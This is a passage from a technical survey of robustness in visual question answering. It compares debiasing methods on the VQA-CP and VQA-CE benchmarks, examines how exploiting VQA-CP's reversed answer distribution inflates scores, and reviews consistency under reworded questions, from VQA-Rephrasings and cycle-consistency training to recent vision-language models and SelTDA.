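2. Estimate how much each object contributes to the model's probability for the correct answer.
3. Hide the objects with the highest contributions, adding objects until they exceed 65% of a weighted total.
4. Show the model only those important objects. Remove its most probable answers from the correct answers for the altered photograph.

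If a question asks the colour of a man's tie and the model answers "green" when shown only the tie, CSS labels a copy of the image without the tie "not green". CSS also alters questions by hiding a word such as "tie" and keeping the opening words. The altered examples don't need human labelling.

CSS alone raises UpDown's VQA-CP score only from 39.68% to 41.16%. When CSS is combined with LMH, the score reaches 58.95%, a record at the time.

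Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) describe a simpler method, RandImg, in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. They pair each training question with a random photograph as well as its own, and use the loss

loss = ordinary loss + λ × P(original answer | question, random photograph).

The number λ sets the strength of the second term. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 for a banana question paired with a photograph of a street, training lowers that probability and, because probabilities add up to 1, raises those of other answers. On a yes/no question, the only serious alternative is the opposite answer. RandImg raises that answer's probability even when the original answer is also right for the random photograph, for example when "Is it daytime?" is paired with another daytime scene.

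### Large gains on VQA-CP, small ones on VQA-CE

Dancette and colleagues applied seven methods to UpDown, trained each version on VQA v2 and scored it on VQA-CE. The VQA-CP scores in the table come from versions trained on the VQA-CP training set.

| Method | VQA-CP | VQA-CE | Easy examples | All VQA v2 validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown alone | 39.74% | 33.91% | 76.69% | 63.52% |
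| RUBi | 44.23% | 32.25% | 75.03% | 61.88% |
| ESR | 48.50% | 33.26% | 76.18% | 62.96% |
| LMH+RMFE | 54.55% | 33.14% | 73.32% | 60.96% |
| LMH | 52.05% | 34.26% | 73.12% | 61.15% |
| LMH+CSS | 58.95% | 34.36% | 62.08% | 53.55% |
| RandImg | 55.37% | 34.41% | 76.21% | 63.34% |
| LfF | 39.49% | 34.27% | 76.60% | 63.57% |

LMH+CSS adds 19 points on VQA-CP but only 0.45 on VQA-CE, and its overall accuracy on VQA v2 falls by 9.97 points. These changes are equivalent to about 285 more full-credit answers on counterexamples and about 21,600 fewer on easy examples, or 76 lost for each one gained. A model that stops using shortcuts can be expected to lose some accuracy on easy examples, where shortcuts work. But if the model had replaced them with a better way of answering, its accuracy on counterexamples should have risen much more. RUBi lowers accuracy on both groups.

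RandImg has the largest gain on VQA-CE, 0.50 points, and lowers the overall score by only 0.18 points. Even this gain could be chance, since Dancette and colleagues report a single score per method. When Cadene and colleagues ran RUBi five times on VQA-CP, changing only the random seed, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.51 points.

Repeating the analysis with COCO's human-made object labels turned LMH+CSS's gain into a loss of 0.50 points. On the original 2015 dataset, RandImg lost 0.62 points on the counterexamples. LfF ("Learning from Failure") was the only method that improved both the counterexamples and overall accuracy in all three analyses, by 0.34 to 0.41 points on the counterexamples. LfF uses a deliberately biased classifier to train a less biased one. Unlike the other methods, it was not designed for VQA-CP, where it scores slightly below UpDown alone.

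The rows may also combine different settings of the same method. Dancette and colleagues reimplemented the methods, but several of their VQA-CP scores exactly match those in the original papers. The RandImg score of 55.37% comes from a version with λ = 12. When Teney and colleagues retrained that version on VQA v2, it lost 2.69 points, far more than the 0.18 that Dancette and colleagues found. Dancette and colleagues may therefore have used a weaker setting. This makes the RandImg row less reliable for comparison, but it probably doesn't explain why all seven methods helped so little on VQA-CE.

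### Guessing the opposite of the usual answer

Dancette and colleagues argue that most of these methods benefit from knowing how VQA-CP changed the answers. Teney and colleagues had already made this argument, calling VQA-CP an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

In VQA-CP, answers that are rare in training are common in the test set, and vice versa. Teney and colleagues exploited this with a program that ignores the photograph and reads only the question's first few words. It counts how often each answer followed those words in training, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count. If "yes" occurred 90 times and "no" 10 times, it answers "no" 90% of the time.

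They compared this program with UpDown, a version of UpDown that always gives its second-highest-scoring answer, and RandImg at two strengths. To check for side effects, they also tested each on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's training data, where the answers common in training are still common.

| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other | All VQA-CP test questions | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
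| Random, favouring rare answers | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 24.35% |
| UpDown | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% | 64.73% |
| UpDown, second choice | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% | 30.90% |
| RandImg, λ = 5 | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 51.15% | 59.28% |
| RandImg, λ = 12 | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 55.37% | 54.24% |

In Teney and colleagues' comparison, the random program beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. The program has no practical use, but its result shows that a method can score high on these questions without using the image.

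RandImg's gain has much the same source. Based on the scores, about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% are number questions and 56% are "other". With λ = 12, RandImg gains 16.55 points over UpDown, and all but about 0.1 of those points come from yes/no and number questions. The imbalance is even clearer for RUBi, which raises UpDown's yes/no score from 42.27% to 67.05% but lowers its "other" score from 46.05% to 39.61%.

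An ordinary UpDown trained only on "other" questions scores 45.96% on them. Using it for those questions and the random program for the rest would score about 57% on VQA-CP, close to the record of 58.95% and higher than every method in Dancette and colleagues' comparison except LMH+CSS. A simple classifier can tell the question types apart more than 99% of the time.

Two common practices made the problem harder to see. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers used test scores to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. They also measured accuracy on ordinary questions only after retraining the model on VQA v2. Since "yes" and "no" are more evenly balanced there, a method that favours rare answers loses less accuracy. RandImg with λ = 12 loses 10.5 points on the held-out VQA-CP questions but only 2.69 after retraining on VQA v2.

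VQA-CE avoids the retraining problem because the scores on counterexamples, on easy examples and overall all come from the same trained model. Researchers can still tune their methods to it, since its questions come from the VQA v2 validation set, which they routinely use to choose settings.

### What defenders can answer

Clark and colleagues said they aimed to show that people can train a model to avoid a misleading pattern once they have identified it. They disclosed that they had used the test set to choose the strength of LMH's extra term, and called this an important caveat.

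LMH also helps on tasks where the test does not reverse the usual answers. One of Clark and colleagues' tests adds a misleading sentence to each passage in a reading task. LMH raised a model's score for overlap with the correct answer on this test from 42.54 to 51.84, though its score on ordinary passages fell from 80.61 to 75.94. This is good evidence that the idea is useful beyond VQA-CP, but the researchers again had to know what kind of mistake to expect. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) proposes relaxing that requirement by learning the bias during training instead of specifying it in advance.

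VQA-CE only partly matches the scope of RUBi and LMH, which target regularities in the question, while most of VQA-CE's rules also involve objects. But the rules that use only words also fail on VQA-CE's counterexamples, and a question-only network does badly on them, so a method that made a model rely less on the question should help at least somewhat. LMH could in principle target multimodal shortcuts too, because its simple model can be any predictor, including one built from VQA-CE's rules.

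The best evidence that some methods work comes from "other" questions, where guessing rare answers doesn't help. Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on these alone. When they trained and tested only on "other" questions, RandImg with λ = 4 raised UpDown's test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% but lowered its accuracy on held-out questions from 59.14% to 56.89%. Gradient supervision, an earlier method that learns from pairs of similar examples with different answers, improved both, by 1.37 points on the test and 1.36 on held-out questions. These gains are modest, but they are stronger evidence than a 16-point gain that comes almost entirely from yes/no and number questions.

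### Later methods and generative models

Ma and colleagues divide the methods published by 2023 into four families. The first combines the model with a biased one, as LMH does, and the second adds training data, as CSS does. The third, contrastive learning, trains a model to tell matching question–image pairs from mismatched ones. The fourth reorders candidate answers after the model produces them. Ma and colleagues also note that researchers had done little work on the robustness of models that generate their answers.

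Researchers have continued to work on older designs. *QIRL* (2025) uses contrastive learning to improve how a conventional VQA model relates questions to images, and adds a component that detects and filters out irrelevant inputs.

Some of these methods are easier to apply to generative models than others. RUBi and LMH adjust the probability of every answer on a fixed list, and a generative model has no such list. CSS and RandImg mainly change the training examples, which is possible with both classifiers and generative models, though a target such as "not green" is awkward for a model that writes its answers.

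*Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) argues that current vision-language models have more prior knowledge than older VQA models and can exploit subtler shortcuts. A question-only model trained on VQA v2 can capture that dataset's patterns, but would probably miss many that a large generative model learned from web data. One response has been to change the test instead of the training method. MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, takes its questions from six existing benchmarks and excludes those that models could answer without the image.

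## Reworded questions: VQA-Rephrasings and consistent answers

A VQA model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it. Shah and colleagues built VQA-Rephrasings to measure how often this happens.

### How people wrote the rewordings

Shah and colleagues picked one question at random for each of the 40,504 photographs in VQA v2's validation set. An annotator saw the question and its answer, but not the photograph, and wrote three rewordings that should have the same answer. The researchers suggested using synonyms, changing the word order or shortening the question, and ruled out tiny changes. They also asked annotators to think about how they would have asked the question themselves.

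The instructions included three unacceptable rewordings of "What color are the plastic utensils?", which has the answer "white":

| Unacceptable rewording | Problem |
|---|---|
| Do you think the plastic utensils are white in color? | The answer is now yes or no, not a colour |
| Plastic utensils, what color? | The grammar is wrong |
| What color are the utensils? | It no longer asks about the plastic ones |

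In a trial with 50 questions, Shah and colleagues got better rewordings when they showed annotators only bad examples than when they showed only good examples, both kinds or none.

Next, annotators compared each rewording with the original question and rejected it if it was ungrammatical or could have a different answer. They rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings (1.1%), and annotators wrote replacements. Counting the originals, the dataset has 162,016 questions. Rewordings of "How many parking meters do you see?" include "Do you know how many parking meters are there?" and "What is the quantity of parking meters present?"

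Shah and colleagues don't describe having people answer the reworded questions about the photograph, so a model's answer to a rewording counts as right if it matches the answers people gave to the original question.

### The consensus score

The consensus score, CS(*k*), measures how often a model answers several wordings of a question correctly. For one question with *n* wordings, it is

CS(*k*) = (groups of *k* wordings with every answer correct) / (all groups of *k* wordings).

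In VQA-Rephrasings, *n* is 4, and the published score is the average over all questions.

If a model answers three of the four wordings correctly, CS(1) is 3/4. Three of the six pairs of wordings leave out the one the model got wrong, so CS(2) is 1/2. Only one of the four groups of three leaves it out, so CS(3) is 1/4. The single group of four includes it, so CS(4) is 0.

| Wordings answered correctly | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
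|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score counts an answer as correct if its VQA accuracy is above zero, so only one of the ten annotators needs to have given it. In the earlier example of the cat on the couch, "blanket" earns 30% under the standard formula but counts as fully correct here. CS(1) is therefore higher than ordinary accuracy. Pythia, one of the models Shah and colleagues tested, averages 56.7% accuracy over all four wordings but has a CS(1) of 63.43%.

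### Accuracy, consistency and consensus

Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose all ten annotators say that a banana is yellow, and measure consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer:

| Answers to the four wordings | Accuracy | Consistency | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow, yellow, yellow, yellow | 100% | 100% | 100% |
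| yellow, yellow, yellow, green | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| green, green, green, green | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| green, brown, white, black | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that wrongly answers "green" to every rephrasing of a question is perfectly consistent, but its consensus score for that question is zero. This is an advantage over measuring consistency alone.

Two models with the same accuracy can have very different consensus scores. A model that answers all four wordings correctly for half the questions, and none for the rest, has an accuracy and a CS(4) of 50%. A model that answers only two of the four wordings correctly for every question also has an accuracy of 50%, but its CS(4) is zero.

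Because the definition of "correct" is generous, a model can also have a perfect consensus score without being consistent. If different annotators said the cat was lying on a "couch", "sofa", "blanket" or "cushion", a model could give each answer once and still have a CS(4) of 100%. For a yes/no question, it could even answer "yes" to two wordings and "no" to the other two, as long as at least one annotator had given each answer.

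### Results in 2019

Shah and colleagues trained four models, BUTD (also known as UpDown), Pythia, BAN and MUTAN, on VQA v2's training questions and tested them on VQA-Rephrasings. BUTD won the VQA Challenge in 2017, and an ensemble of Pythia models won it in 2018. BAN had the best published score for a single model without extra training data. Only MUTAN represents the question with a pretrained sentence encoder.

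| Model | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 60.55% | 46.96% | 40.54% | 34.47% | 61.51% | 51.22% |
| Pythia | 63.43% | 52.03% | 45.94% | 39.49% | 64.08% | 54.20% |
| BAN | 64.88% | 53.08% | 47.45% | 39.87% | 64.97% | 55.87% |
| MUTAN | 56.68% | 43.63% | 38.94% | 32.76% | 59.08% | 46.87% |

Rewording a question lowers accuracy by 9 to 12 points, and no model answers all four wordings correctly for more than 40% of the questions. MUTAN loses the most accuracy, even though it encodes the question as a whole sentence.

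Pythia's score falls from 63.43% on CS(1) to 39.49% on CS(4), though some drop is expected for a model that makes mistakes. If Pythia had a 63.43% chance of answering each wording correctly, independent of the others, it would get all four right only 16% of the time (0.6343⁴). If it always got either all four right or none, its CS(4) would equal its CS(1). Its actual CS(4) is about halfway between these two cases.

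The individual consensus scores need some caution because several rows conflict with the formula. Only questions with exactly three correct wordings lower the score from CS(3) to CS(4), and they lower it by the same amount from CS(2) to CS(3), so the earlier fall must be at least as large as the later one. For BAN, however, the score falls by 5.63 points from CS(2) to CS(3) and then by 7.58 from CS(3) to CS(4). MUTAN and Pythia have the same problem, and Shah and colleagues do not explain it. The overall decline is probably real, but differences of one or two points between consensus scores mean little.

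### When a rewording changes the question

Because annotators wrote without seeing the photograph, they could not tell when a small change in meaning would matter. Some of the examples that Shah and colleagues published as good rewordings could have a different answer from the original, depending on the photograph. The photographs described here are invented:

| Original question | Rewording | Photograph that separates them |
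|---|---|---|
| Are all the ducks swimming? | Are all of the ducks on the water swimming? | One duck is standing on the bank |
| Is this a low calorie meal? | Is this meal healthy? | A salad with plenty of nuts and avocado |
| Do the pillows match the bedspread? | Is the pattern on pillows and bedspread similar? | Plain blue pillows on a blue striped bedspread |
| Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats? | What type of boats are mainly in the harbour? | A yacht marina with nearly all the yachts out at sea and several fishing boats moored |
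| What is in the basket? | What does the basket mainly contain? | A basket of papers with a remote control on top |

The last rewording changes only the emphasis. "Remote" is a good answer to "What is in the basket?", but with "mainly" added, the answer should be "paper". A model that gave these two answers would answer both questions correctly, but it would lose credit on the rewording if all the annotators had answered "remote" to the original.

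Rewordings that changed a question's meaning are unlikely to explain most of the lost accuracy. Even if Pythia scored zero on all of them and did as well on the rest as on the original questions, 15% of the rewordings would have to be faulty to lower its accuracy from 64.08% to 54.20%. The checkers rejected 1.1%, so they would have had to miss many times more faulty rewordings than they caught.

CS(4) is more sensitive to faulty rewordings, since a single one loses all the credit for a question. If 5% of rewordings had a different answer from the original, about 14% of questions would have at least one such rewording (1 − 0.95³). Even a careful reader might therefore score well below 100%. Shah and colleagues do not report how people score on the rewordings, so it is unclear how much the models could improve.

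### Cycle-consistency training

The obvious way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it on many rewordings, but people would have to write them. Shah and colleagues instead had a second model generate questions during training. Their method, cycle-consistency, works as follows:

1. The VQA model receives an image *I* and a question *Q* and predicts an answer, *A*′.
2. A question generator receives the image and *A*′ and writes a new question, *Q*′.
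3. The VQA model answers *Q*′, giving a second answer, *A*″.
4. Training adjusts both models so that *A*′ and *A*″ match the correct answer, *A*, and *Q*′ resembles *Q*.

The total loss is

loss = *L*(*A*, *A*′) + 1.0 × *L*(*Q*, *Q*′) + 0.5 × *L*(*A*, *A*″).

The first term is the ordinary loss for answering the original question. The second penalises the generator for departing from the original question, and the third penalises a wrong answer to the generated question. Because the third term compares *A*″ with the correct answer rather than with *A*′, a model cannot reduce it by giving the same wrong answer to both questions.

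A question is hard to infer from its answer alone, because "yes" could answer thousands of questions about any photograph. Shah and colleagues therefore give the generator the parts of the image that the VQA model attended to when answering. The generator also receives the probabilities of all possible answers and some random noise.

Many generated questions are not valid rewordings. A filter keeps a generated question only if the VQA model answers it correctly or if the model's internal representation of it is very similar to that of the original question (cosine similarity above 0.9). Questions that the model already answers correctly add little to the loss, so the model probably learns most from close rewordings that it gets wrong. The filter also lets through a question with a different meaning if its answer is the same.

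Shah and colleagues also leave out the last term of the loss for the first 5,500 training steps. Otherwise, the generator might learn to produce meaningless questions while the VQA model learns to give the expected answers to them.

Without the filter, BAN had to answer every generated question, and its accuracy on VQA v2's test questions fell from 69.64% to 66.31%. With the filter, it rose to 69.87%. BUTD and Pythia showed the same pattern, with final gains of 1.30 and 0.45 points. Forcing Pythia to look at the same parts of the image for each wording lowered its accuracy by 1.34 points.

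Each cell in the next table shows the score on VQA-Rephrasings after ordinary training and then after cycle-consistency training:

| Model | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 60.55% → 61.66% | 46.96% → 50.79% | 40.54% → 44.68% | 34.47% → 42.55% | 61.51% → 62.44% | 51.22% → 52.58% |
| Pythia | 63.43% → 64.36% | 52.03% → 55.45% | 45.94% → 50.92% | 39.49% → 44.30% | 64.08% → 64.52% | 54.20% → 55.65% |
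| BAN | 64.88% → 65.77% | 53.08% → 56.94% | 47.45% → 51.76% | 39.87% → 48.18% | 64.97% → 65.87% | 55.87% → 56.59% |

Models trained with cycle consistency more often answer several wordings of the same question correctly, although they do not give many more correct answers overall. Shah and colleagues show an example in which the correct answer is "yellow". Pythia answered "yellow" to two wordings of the question and "blue" to the other two. After cycle-consistency training, it answered "yellow" to all four.

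The method barely reduced the difference in accuracy between original and reworded questions, which is still about 9 to 10 points. For BAN, the difference grew slightly, from 9.10 to 9.28. BAN's reported gain of 8.31 points in CS(4) is also probably too high. Given its CS(2) and CS(3), its CS(4) before cycle-consistency training must have been at least 41.82%, not the reported 39.87%, so the gain would be at most 6.36 points.

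### Pretraining the language encoder

Part of the problem was that these models had learned language mostly from VQA questions. In *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?*, Jolly and Kapoor replaced BUTD's question encoder with SBERT, which is pretrained on large amounts of text to give sentences with similar meanings similar representations. They also trained three versions of LXMERT, a model designed for pretraining on images and text together.

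| Model | Original questions | Rewordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 63.13% | 54.27% | 8.86 |
| BUTD with SBERT | 62.50% | 57.21% | 5.29 |
| LXMERT, no pretraining | 63.86% | 54.79% | 9.07 |
| LXMERT, language encoder pretrained on text | 64.86% | 58.21% | 6.65 |
| LXMERT, pretrained on images and text | 73.61% | 66.27% | 7.34 |

SBERT raised BUTD's accuracy on rewordings by almost 3 points but slightly lowered it on the original questions, which suggests that it helped specifically with unfamiliar wording. A likely reason is that SBERT represented original questions and their rewordings more similarly, with an average similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.60 for BUTD's own encoder.

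Pretraining on images and text raised both of LXMERT's scores by much more, but the difference between them was no smaller than with text pretraining alone. So the model became better at answering questions in general. Architecture seems to matter less, because LXMERT without pretraining did about as well as BUTD.

The loss from rewording also depends on the type of question. The fully pretrained LXMERT lost about 5 points on yes/no and number questions but 9.5 on other questions. Jolly and Kapoor leave the cause of the remaining difference to future work. Exact-match scoring may add to it, since rewording an open question can lead to a differently worded answer.

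### ConClaT: comparing rewordings during training

Ordinary training treats each question separately, even when the data contain several wordings of the same question. In *Contrast and Classify*, Kant, Moudgil and colleagues proposed ConClaT, a training method that also uses information about which questions mean the same thing.

The rewordings were produced by translating each VQA v2 training question into another language and back, using 88 pairs of translation models. This gave 27 different rewordings per question. Those with a similarity to the original below 0.95 were discarded, and three of the rest were chosen at random.

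ConClaT alternates between the ordinary loss and a contrastive loss, which compares the model's internal representations of different examples. Each representation combines an image and a question. The contrastive loss for example *i* is

loss = −Σ *w* × log [ exp(sim(*i*, *p*) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(*i*, *k*) / τ) ] / Σ *w*.

Here *p* stands for each example in the batch with the same answer as *i*, and *k* for every example other than *i*. "Sim" is the similarity of two representations, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The weight *w* is more than 1 if *p* is a rewording of the question in *i*, and 1 otherwise.

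Suppose a batch contains a question, a rewording of it, and a question with a different answer, and τ is 0.1 (the numbers in this example are invented). If the original's similarity is 0.9 to the rewording and 0.7 to the other question, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both similarities are 0.7, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training to reduce the loss therefore makes the representations of rewordings more alike and separates them from those of questions with different answers.

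Kant and colleagues make some comparisons deliberately difficult by including questions about the same photograph, and similarly worded questions, whose answers differ from the original's. The model cannot separate all of these from the original using only the image or only the question.

| Training | CS(3) | CS(4) | VQA v2 validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, original questions | 55.10% | 51.82% | 66.46% |
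| Ordinary loss, with added rewordings | 55.53% | 52.36% | 66.31% |
| ConClaT, with added rewordings | 57.08% | 53.99% | 66.98% |
| Contrastive loss first, then ordinary loss | 52.63% | 49.20% | 64.21% |

ConClaT's reported gain of 1.63 points in CS(4) is relative to ordinary training on the same rewordings, so the extra data do not explain it. Adding the rewordings without the contrastive loss raised CS(4) by only 0.54 points. Kant and colleagues also report gains on VQA 2.0 (another name for VQA v2) of 0.78 points, from 69.22% to 70.00%, on one of the two standard groups of test questions and 0.29 points on the other.

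These gains are all small, and Kant and colleagues report one score per setting, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The starting model mattered more. With ordinary training and no rewordings, it scored 3.64 points higher in CS(4) than BAN with cycle-consistency, despite slightly lower accuracy on VQA v2. The starting model includes a pretrained language encoder, and Jolly and Kapoor's results suggest that the encoder helped.

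### Current models and reworded questions

More recent studies use different questions and mostly reword them with language models or fixed templates, so their results are not comparable with the consensus scores from 2019.

In *MM-R³*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) took long questions about infographics, and long questions about photographs that require outside knowledge to answer. They had GPT-3.5 write three rewordings of each, 3,516 in total. They counted a response as accurate if it contained the reference answer, and a pair of responses as consistent if a program rated their similarity in meaning above 0.7.

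Generative models often choose words partly at random, so they can give different answers to exactly the same question. To allow for this, Chou and colleagues also put each question to the models four times without changing it. The table shows six of the nine models:

| Model | Accuracy, question repeated | Accuracy, question reworded | Consistency, question repeated | Consistency, question reworded |
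|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.06% | 46.99% | 85.42% | 60.87% |
| Gemini | 47.50% | 39.35% | 86.75% | 58.26% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.05% | 36.31% | 93.25% | 55.34% |
| GPT-4V | 53.26% | 50.22% | 76.09% | 55.26% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 40.02% | 31.01% | 100.00% | 48.47% |
| BLIP-2 | 30.29% | 25.13% | 100.00% | 48.15% |

Rewording lowered GPT-4o's consistency by about 25 points more than chance variation did. Some of this may be due to rewordings that changed the question's meaning, because people judged only 93% of a sample of 300 to mean the same as the original. If 7% of rewordings are faulty, about 14% of pairs include at least one, so they could explain at most 14 of the 25 points. Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, so the figures don't show how consistent the best current systems are.

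In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, the question is what some copper vessels are made of. One model answered "stainless steel" to all three wordings, so its answers were consistent but wrong. Several other models answered "copper" to some wordings but "yes" to "Can you identify the material from which the vessels in the picture were made?" "Yes" answers that question literally but doesn't tell the asker the material. VQA-Rephrasings has similar indirect questions, such as "Do you know how many parking meters are there?"

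In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) used a language model to reword each NaturalBench question in ten ways. They switched off random word choice in the models they tested, so any change in the answer came from the wording. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, gave the same answer to every wording for 67% of the questions. It answered 85% of these correctly, compared with 78.7% of all questions, which implies about 66% accuracy on the questions where its answer changed.

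An answer that changes with the wording is therefore a useful warning that the model may be wrong, but a stable answer can be wrong too. By the same figures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same wrong answer to every wording for about 10% of all the questions. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also sensitive to rewording, but they give detailed results for those two models only for changes to the image.

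Models are more stable on simple questions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used eight ways of asking for an object's colour and reports that three open models had the same outcome for all eight in 81.7% of cases on average. InternVL-26B was less stable, with a success rate of 55–57% for "Can you tell me the color of the {object}?" and "Describe the color of the {object} in the image", but above 76% for the other wordings.

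Medical researchers have studied rewording closely because two doctors may ask about the same finding in different words. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording changed a model's answer to 14.6% of yes/no questions about chest X-rays. When trained only for consistency, the model learned to give the same answer to every question. The researchers avoided this by also training it for accuracy, much as cycle-consistency compares each answer with the correct one.

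A model can also be consistent because it ignores the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that models given only the text can keep the same answer across most rewordings of a question, because they rely on language priors. Some models that paid more attention to the diseased part of an image were more sensitive to wording. Consistency is therefore worth measuring only alongside accuracy and a test of whether the model uses the image.

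### Rewording the question and changing the prompt

A prompt for a current model usually contains more than a question. It may include an instruction such as "answer with a single word", a description of the role the model should play, or a list of lettered options. VQA-Rephrasings changes none of these, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to the prompt's format.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) measured accuracy and consistency separately for four models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the question had no detectable effect on any model's accuracy, but it changed 8–23% of the answers. Accuracy can stay the same while answers change if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

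Changing the text around the question also affected the answers. SlideChat, the most stable of the four models, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the question varied. A single line describing a role significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model.

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the labels of the answer options, the punctuation between a label and its option, and the separator between options. None of these changes alters the question, but the results were unstable across formats. *Promptception* (2025) found that ten models were sensitive to how instructions were worded on three multiple-choice benchmarks. A difference in accuracy between two models may therefore partly reflect how well the prompt suits each one.

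Format and wording may also affect a model's internal workings differently. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the internal values at the positions of the prompt's words and checked whether the answer followed the replaced values or those at the image's positions. For questions about the relative positions of objects, the answer followed the word positions in at least 86% of cases for the original question and two rewordings. Rewording did not change the main route, through word or image positions, in any task tested, but switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed the route for recognising objects. A model can use the same route for two wordings and still answer them differently, so this finding does not contradict the instability that the other studies measured.

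## Fine-tuning and data augmentation measured on all three tests

Most of the training methods described so far have results on only one or two of the three tests. Kant and colleagues, for example, measured ConClaT on reworded questions but not on VQA-CE or AdVQA. Some other methods have scores on all three, which show whether one change to a model's training helps with new questions, misleading cues and unfamiliar wording.

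### SelTDA: a model that writes its own training questions

Khan, BG and colleagues (2023), in *Q*, looked for a way to fine-tune a vision-language model when the target dataset is small. Their main example is A-OKVQA, which has about 17,000 training questions that require knowledge from outside the photograph. Writing more such questions by hand is expensive, but photographs without questions are easy to get.

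The model is BLIP, which learned from 129 million image-text pairs. In a preliminary experiment, Khan and colleagues had BLIP caption 1,000 images, turned each caption into a yes/no question and put the questions to a version of BLIP fine-tuned on VQA v2. It answered "no" to at least 5% of them, and to 15% when the captions were more varied. Some of the captions behind these "no" answers were wrong, but many were correct, so the researchers suspected that BLIP can express knowledge in free text that it does not use when answering questions.

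Their method, SelTDA (Self-Taught Data Augmentation), tries to turn this knowledge into training data:

1. Fine-tune one copy of BLIP, the teacher, to write a question and its answer when it receives only an image.
2. Give the teacher unlabelled COCO photographs and collect the pairs it writes.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of BLIP, the student, on the real and generated pairs together.

The teacher learns from the real A-OKVQA questions, each written out as one text of the form "Question: … Answer: …". Its loss is

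loss = −Σ log P(next token | earlier tokens, image).

The teacher learns P(*Q*, *A* | *I*), the probability of a question and answer given an image, while the student learns P(*A* | *Q*, *I*). Unlike the teacher, the generator in cycle-consistency training needs an answer before it can generate a question. The teacher samples words partly at random, so it can generate several different questions about the same image.

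Many of the generated answers are wrong. Khan and colleagues checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand and judged 88% of the answers correct for questions that only required identifying something, 70% for questions that required visual reasoning, and 62% for questions that required outside knowledge.

The baseline for the robustness tests is a BLIP model trained on VQA v2 and then on the 17,000 A-OKVQA questions. The other rows show the results of adding generated pairs to the second stage.

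| Generated pairs | AdVQA | VQA-CE | VQA-Rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.06% | 51.43% | 65.88% |
| 2,000 | 37.09% | 52.96% | 67.94% |
| 4,500 | 36.99% | 53.15% | 67.98% |
| 8,000 | 37.34% | 53.33% | 67.57% |
| 12,000 | 37.43% | 52.62% | 67.35% |
| 17,000 | 36.95% | 52.05% | 66.95% |
| 34,000 | 36.89% | 51.00% | 65.64% |
| 51,000 | 36.06% | 50.25% | 64.78% |

The largest gains are 6.37 points on AdVQA, 1.90 on VQA-CE and 2.10 on VQA-Rephrasings. Khan and colleagues report one score per setting, but all seven student models beat the baseline on AdVQA by at least 5 points, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. With 34,000 or more generated pairs, the scores on VQA-CE and VQA-Rephrasings fall below the baseline. The researchers suggest that random sampling may bring in information irrelevant to the task.

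Their article mistakenly cites the AVQA article as the source of AdVQA. The examples in their article include AdVQA's question about the brand of a TV, so the scores are almost certainly for AdVQA. Their article also says VQA-Rephrasings comes from VQA v2's test set rather than the validation set, which is the correct source.

### How much of the gain is recovered counting

Khan and colleagues present these gains as greater robustness, but their baseline was unusually weak on number questions. It scored only 13.49% on those in VQA v2 and 13.06% on those in VQA-Rephrasings, although it had earlier trained on VQA v2. They attribute the low scores to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while it learns a new task. A-OKVQA has few questions that require counting.

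Their examples suggest that the baseline had partly stopped answering counting questions with numbers. It answered "computer" when asked how many screens were on, "white" when asked for the number of toilet rolls, and "yes" when asked for the number of clipboards on a wall.

Generated pairs largely fixed this. The teacher's questions often begin with "how", and often with "how many", so the student is trained on questions with numeric answers. With 4,500 generated pairs, accuracy on the number questions in VQA-Rephrasings rose from 13.06% to 35.91%.

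That increase alone could explain the whole gain on VQA-Rephrasings. Khan and colleagues do not say what share of its questions have numbers for answers, but the share is 12.31% in VQA v2's test set. If it is the same here, number questions contributed

0.1231 × (35.91 − 13.06) ≈ 2.8 points,

which is more than the total gain of 2.1. Accuracy on the remaining questions must then have fallen. The same calculation for the other settings with published number scores gives these estimates:

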